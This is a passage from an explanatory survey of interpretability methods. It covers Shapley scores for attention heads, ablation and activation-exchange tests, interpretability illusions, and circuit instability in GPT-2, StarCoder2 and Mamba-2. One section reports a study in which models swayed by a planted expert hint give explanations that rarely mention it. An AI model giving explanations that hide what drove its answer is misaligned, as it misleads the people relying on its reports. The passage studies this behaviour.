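The ranking may not apply to other questions. The classifier scored 0.867 on the kind of data it was trained on (guessing would score 0.5). On other datasets, it did no better than the plain average of all the heads, which scored 0.736. The weights it had learned for particular heads, which the SHAP scores describe, therefore gave no measurable benefit on those datasets.

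Ostmeier and colleagues also propose that narrow attention marks patterns that training has settled. Their evidence comes from a separate experiment on successive versions of another model, OLMo-2-1B, not from the SHAP scores. When the model learned to answer a question, its attention on that question became slightly narrower. They note that they did not measure the training signal reaching each head, which also affects how much its attention would change.

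### When removing "good" and "bad" heads both helped

Katzy and colleagues studied StarCoder2, a family of code-completion models, on tasks such as predicting the end of a line. A separate network sorted each head's attention patterns into categories, and a classifier used these categories to predict whether a completion was correct. Its accuracy was 55% to 70%, depending on the task. SHAP then identified the heads whose patterns contributed most to the classifier's predictions of correct or incorrect completions.

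Katzy and colleagues tested whether a positive score means that a head helps the model and a negative score means that it causes errors. They set selected heads to zero in StarCoder2 itself and ran the model on 1,000 completions it had originally got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. If this reading of the scores were correct, removing positive heads should have reduced accuracy and removing negative ones should have increased it.

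Removing a few heads with large scores of either sign increased accuracy. In the largest model, the net gain on line endings reached 271 of 2,000 completions. Removing many such heads eventually made every answer wrong, whereas performance declined only gradually when the researchers removed random heads or heads with scores near zero. The size of a score therefore helped to find heads that matter, but its sign did not show whether a head helped or harmed the model, at least for these heads and this type of ablation.

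The gain may also be smaller in ordinary use, because the model originally got half of the test cases wrong. For example, an ablation that corrects 300 of 1,000 wrong completions and spoils 30 of 1,000 right ones would have a net gain of 270. At the same rates, if the model normally gets 95% of completions right, the ablation would correct 15 errors in every 1,000 completions and introduce about 29.

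Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce each answer. Removing a few heads would settle the competition, and removing many would destroy the last working circuit. This could explain both the gains and the collapse, but they did not identify any of the circuits and say the idea needs more research. They also say that the method finds patterns worth investigating but does not reveal detailed mechanisms.

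*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes a similar route from a classifier to a language model. The paper reports Shapley scores for the heads and neurons that help a classifier to detect stereotypes. The next step is to set the selected neurons to zero in the language model and test it on StereoSet, a benchmark that combines two percentages:

iCAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS)/50.

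LMS is the percentage of times the model ranks a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one, and SS is the percentage of times it ranks a stereotype above its opposite. The best SS is 50, which a model can reach by choosing at random between the stereotype and its opposite. If LMS is 90 and SS is 65, the score is 63. If ablation lowers LMS to 85 and makes the choice between stereotype and opposite random, the score rises to 85. The ablated neurons might have stored stereotypes, or they might only have helped the model detect the word that distinguishes the two sentences.

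## What further tests can establish about a mechanism

Wang and colleagues describe L8H6, one of the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, as steering the name movers away from the repeated name. This description doesn't specify what the head sends them. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it could send the name to avoid ("John") or the position to avoid (that of the second name). The head's average effect of 0.60 is consistent with both, so a claim that L8H6 carries the position needs other evidence.

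The table lists five tests that can provide evidence about a mechanism. For each test, it gives one rival explanation that a positive result would rule out and one that it would not.

| Test | Rival excluded | Rival that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Compare L8H6 with heads that matter equally for ordinary text | Losing any important head does the same damage | L8H6 matters for this task but sends the name |
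| Ablate L8H6 with the name movers present, then with them absent | L8H6 affects the answer by a separate route | It sends the name movers the name |
| Ablate everything outside the circuit | The task needs heads outside the circuit | Heads inside it have other roles than the stated ones |
| Exchange L8H6's output between prompts that differ only in name order | L8H6 sends only the name | It sends data from which later heads work out the position |
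| Check where the name movers attend after the exchange | The exchange disturbs the model in some general way | A different algorithm predicts the same shift |

### Controls for general importance

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes pairing every positive result with a control that could produce the same result without the claimed variable. For an ablation, the control is to remove other components of the same kind, from the same layers, with the same general importance. If removing such heads hurts the name task as much as removing L8H6 does, the ablation is no evidence that L8H6 does anything specific to names.

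Eftekharizadeh's experiments show how much a control can change a conclusion. Language models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. The experiments tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's choice.

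One test copied activations from the answering stage into the explanation stage, which moved the output measure by 0.194. Activations from a prompt that named a different option moved it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from elsewhere, whichever option they carried, so the first result is weak evidence that the activations carried the expert's choice.

Another test fitted a direction in the activations that predicted which option the expert had named, then intervened along it. In the model with the largest effect, this intervention had more effect than one along a random direction with similar statistics. With only that random control, a researcher would have accepted the result, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

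Eftekharizadeh records such failures as "not established" because the model may use the expert's choice by a route the tests missed. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control directions changed its activations by different amounts, so the comparison was uneven.

### Removing and isolating other heads

If L8H6 works through the name movers, ablating it should have less effect once they are removed. Gong and colleagues used the same kind of conditional test to find backup heads. A smaller effect would be evidence against L8H6 affecting the answer by a separate route. If some effect remained, backup heads might be reading the same signal. Neither result would show whether the signal encodes a name or a position.

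Tests of whether a group of heads is sufficient can leave the claimed mechanism untested. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) copied the clean outputs of selected heads into a corrupted run and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the original logit difference returned. Three name movers alone recovered 0.964, and sets of 7 to 13 heads recovered between 0.959 and 0.972.

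Restoring the name movers' clean outputs can make the S-inhibition heads seem to contribute almost nothing because, as with L9H9 earlier, those outputs already reflect the S-inhibition heads' effect. The test therefore skips the step that the claim is about. Ablating everything outside the circuit, as Wang and colleagues did, is a better test because the name movers' outputs then still depend on the S-inhibition heads. But a circuit could pass that test whether the S-inhibition heads send the name or the position.

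### Exchanging the position but not the name

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used pairs of prompts that separate the two accounts. One begins "Then, Mary and John went to the store" and the other begins "Then, John and Mary went to the store". Both continue "John gave a book to", so the right answer is "Mary" each time. If researchers run the first prompt with the signal from the second, the accounts predict different answers:

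- If the signal is a name, it means "avoid John" in both prompts. Nothing changes, and the model still answers "Mary".
- If the signal is a position, it changes from "avoid the second name" to "avoid the first name". The name movers now attend to "John", and the model gives the wrong answer.

Makelov and colleagues made the exchange in the residual stream after layer 8. All four S-inhibition heads have added their outputs by that point, so the result concerns the group and not L8H6 alone. They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction for the position, and tested it on names and sentence templates that the search had not used. Exchanging activations along this direction switched the answer to the wrong name, as the position account predicts, in 74.8% of cases.

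They also found that the S-inhibition heads write to the direction. Separately, they calculated the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. A general disturbance would not explain this match. The S-inhibition heads may also send some information about the name, since Wang and colleagues described position as only the dominant part of the signal.

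A stricter test, listed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), is to build a replacement part from the explanation. For L8H6, a researcher could replace the head's output with one of two fixed vectors, one for each position, and see whether the model still handles new names. Researchers have already replaced curve detectors in an image network with handmade versions.

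### Patches that open an unused path

A successful exchange doesn't guarantee that the model normally uses the exchanged direction. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three neurons. The neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only the third neuron passes the input on. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose x is 1, the source input is 5, and a researcher patches along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally. This splits the first neuron's difference of 4 between them, so the neurons change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had replaced the third neuron with its source value.

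Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP block. Wang and colleagues had not found that this block contributed significantly to the task. The block has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity are disconnected from the rest of the model. To detect a misleading direction, Makelov and colleagues removed its disconnected part and patched along the rest. For the residual stream, they treated a direction as connected if the name movers' queries depend on it.

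| What they exchanged | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole layer 8 MLP activity | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Removing the disconnected part of each direction preserves most of the residual-stream direction's effect but eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search can succeed in a block with no learned weights.

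Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part too, because nothing keeps activations out of directions that later weights ignore. For example, they apply the test to the third neuron of the toy network. Patching along its connected part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject this neuron even though it carries the input.

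This toy network can't settle whether the test works. The connected part is less than one unit long, which shrinks the patch. Wu and colleagues expect the result to get worse if this part is rescaled to one unit, as Makelov and colleagues do, but rescaling returns the output to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output depends on only one combination of the neurons. Makelov and colleagues also call the network's distinction between the directions artificial.

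For GPT-2, Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues consider the effect on the logits significant, because several components share the position signal and one of them could shift the logits without changing the answer. On either view, a researcher shouldn't name the MLP direction as the place where GPT-2 stores the position.

### Many explanations for one network

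More than one explanation may survive even when every exchange succeeds. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* use networks small enough for a computer to check a very large number of candidates. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR. There are several ways to do this, such as "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The search found:

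- 85 circuits that give the right answers by themselves;
- an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total;
- 159 ways to match one of two candidate algorithms to the network's neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but multiple explanations remained. The final layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

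The circuit counts are high partly because the criterion was lenient. A circuit only had to give the right answers with the rest of the network removed, so it didn't have to meet the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues. Two circuits that differed by one spare neuron also counted separately. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they had to predict the results of exchanges, and that test still didn't rule out either of two algorithms.

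Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. If researchers allow any reversible transformation of a network's activations, instead of only the usual rotations, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under four further conditions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts.
- Each layer's activations are different for every input.
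- At each layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The transformation can then act as a lookup table. Since every input produces a different activation, the transformation can compute the variable's value for each input and store it in one place. After an exchange, it can convert the result into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The transformation is then performing the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

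Their main language experiment concerns almost the same claim as the one about L8H6. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the first or second name occurs again. A flexible transformation reached perfect interchange accuracy on held-out examples in Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. When the transformation was a rotation, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model came close to perfect only after the model had learned the task in training.

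The proof shows that an exchange tests an algorithm only together with an assumption about how the network stores information. Repeating the search for a suitable transformation on an untrained network is a useful check on whether that assumption is too permissive. The proof doesn't guarantee that researchers could learn such a transformation from limited data, or that the transformation would work for new kinds of input.

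### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

Some researchers who have published conflicting accounts of where a mechanism is located may be describing different parts of the same mechanism. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba-2, a language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Each head has a gate that controls how strongly a token changes the summary. In some heads, the gate responds especially strongly to the marker at the start of a text.

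Without using Shapley values, Jiang and Zhang chose one set of heads that responded to this marker but not to other boundaries, such as line breaks, and a second set with the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. The table shows how much more ablating each set increased prediction error, in nats, than ablating a random set of the same size.

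| Model and predicted text | First set | Second set | First set without shared heads | Second set without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Both full sets matter in every row, so neither is the only important one. When the shared heads are excluded, the last row is the only one where ablating each set does more damage than ablating random heads. Even that row does not establish two alternative mechanisms, because both sets could be parts of one circuit. In GPT-2, for example, the induction heads and the name movers belong to the same circuit, and ablating either group hurts the name task. To show that Mamba-2 has two alternative mechanisms, researchers would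 need to find that each set can perform the task without the other.

The first set of heads also passed a control for general importance. Removing these heads made the larger Mamba-2 model fail all 30 trials of finding a fact in a 1,024-token text, but removing the same number of other heads with strong gate signals left its performance intact. In a Mamba-1 model, the equivalent control stopped retrieval completely.

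Jiang and Zhang identified heads in Mamba-2 by their gate signals, but those signals explain little of the heads' effect on prediction. Changing the signals altered the prediction error by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the heads' outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. A feature used to find an important component may therefore have little to do with why the component is important.

### Ambiguous tests and untested algorithms

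An experiment can test candidate algorithms even when it leaves several of them open. Exchanging the order of the names could have refuted the position account, because it would have been strong evidence against that account if GPT-2 had kept answering "Mary". Neither account predicts a particular Shapley value for L8H6, so the score could not have tested either one.

The result from Sutter and colleagues would undermine this answer if researchers placed no limits on the transformation. With limits, the tests reject some algorithms. For example, tests limited to rotations did not find the position variable in untrained Pythia models.

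*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also discusses a pragmatic reply, that a good explanation need not be the only one. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. An engineer might similarly accept any account of a network that predicts its behaviour and shows how to change it. On this view, a patch that opens an unused path can still help control the model.

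This standard is reasonable, and a Shapley value can meet it for some purposes, such as choosing which experts to prune. But a claim about position has to imply what happens when the names change or switch places, which we can't predict from the score. Two explanations that fit every past experiment may also imply different results for an untried modification, and then it matters which one is right.

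### Sampling error

Even a well-chosen test produces only an estimate, because researchers run it on a limited number of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small for individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. With a popular fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

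They then resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either one. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The search settings could matter even more. For one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuit from one version of the search had only 9% overlap with the median circuit.

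This instability is a different problem from the XOR network having many explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that more data can reduce sampling error, but cannot help researchers choose between explanations that would fit equally well even with unlimited data. The XOR experiment already covered all four combinations of the two bits, so repeating them would not single out one of the 159 matches.

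Asiaee controls the sampling error with confidence intervals that stay valid however often researchers check the results. Researchers often stop sampling when the evidence looks strong, which makes ordinary confidence intervals less reliable than stated. At 95% confidence, 110 samples were enough to certify that the three name movers recover at least 0.90 of the logit difference, and 840 were enough for 0.95.

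The guarantee holds only for the chosen mix of interventions. One compressed version of a digit-recognition network agreed with the original in 99.0% of exchanges when each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

Asiaee also states that the method does not address whether an explanation captures the right causal structure. For example, the name movers' recovery score is now very precise, but it still leaves out the work of the S-inhibition heads. A sampled Shapley value is also an average, so researchers could put similar intervals around it if the metric has fixed upper and lower limits. Knowing the value more precisely would not help them understand the component's role.

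### Choosing what to study

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposals. Shapley values are more useful before the testing stage. They can help researchers decide where to begin, since designing a separate exchange for each of 144 heads or 256 experts would take too long.

A Shapley ranking is a sensible choice because it can find components that single ablations miss, such as the four heads in the earlier threshold example. Dixit and colleagues also used one to find the Mixtral expert that Su and colleagues later found by looking for extreme outputs.

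However, the ranking takes a lot of computation. Sampling 1,000 orders of 256 experts can require up to 256,000 ablated versions of the model, compared with 256 for removing each expert once. The ranking can also miss a component whose positive and negative contributions cancel. Researchers can reduce this risk with almost no extra computation by recording each component's largest and smallest contributions, which they calculate anyway.

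Choosing the top component also introduces a bias. The highest of 144 noisy estimates is probably too high, so a follow-up on the same prompts would tend to exaggerate the head's effect. Asiaee recommends stricter intervals when many components compete, for instance by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of components. Eftekharizadeh set some questions aside until every choice about the experiment was final.

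### When a score supports a stronger conclusion

In an additive game, a component contributes the same amount to every set of other components, so its Shapley value is its effect when it acts alone, when it is the only part missing, and in every case in between. The scores also predict the effect of every combined ablation, so removing two heads that score 2 and 1 lowers the metric by 3.

Attention heads in a model's last layer form a nearly additive game if the metric counts only what they add directly to a logit, because they work in parallel and their outputs add up, apart from the final rescaling. A head's score then shows how strongly it supports an answer, but not how it computed that answer. Researchers have to check that a game is additive by ablating components together.

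If adding a component never lowers the metric, a score of zero shows that the component is a dummy for that metric. None of its marginal contributions can be negative, so they average to zero only if all are zero. Sampling can show that a score is close to zero, but not that it is exactly zero.

A score is also easier to interpret when other evidence has established the component's role. If researchers had shown that L8H6 sends only the position of the repeated name, its Shapley value would measure how much the answer depends on that signal, for the chosen prompts and ablation. If the head also sends information about the name itself, the value combines both contributions.
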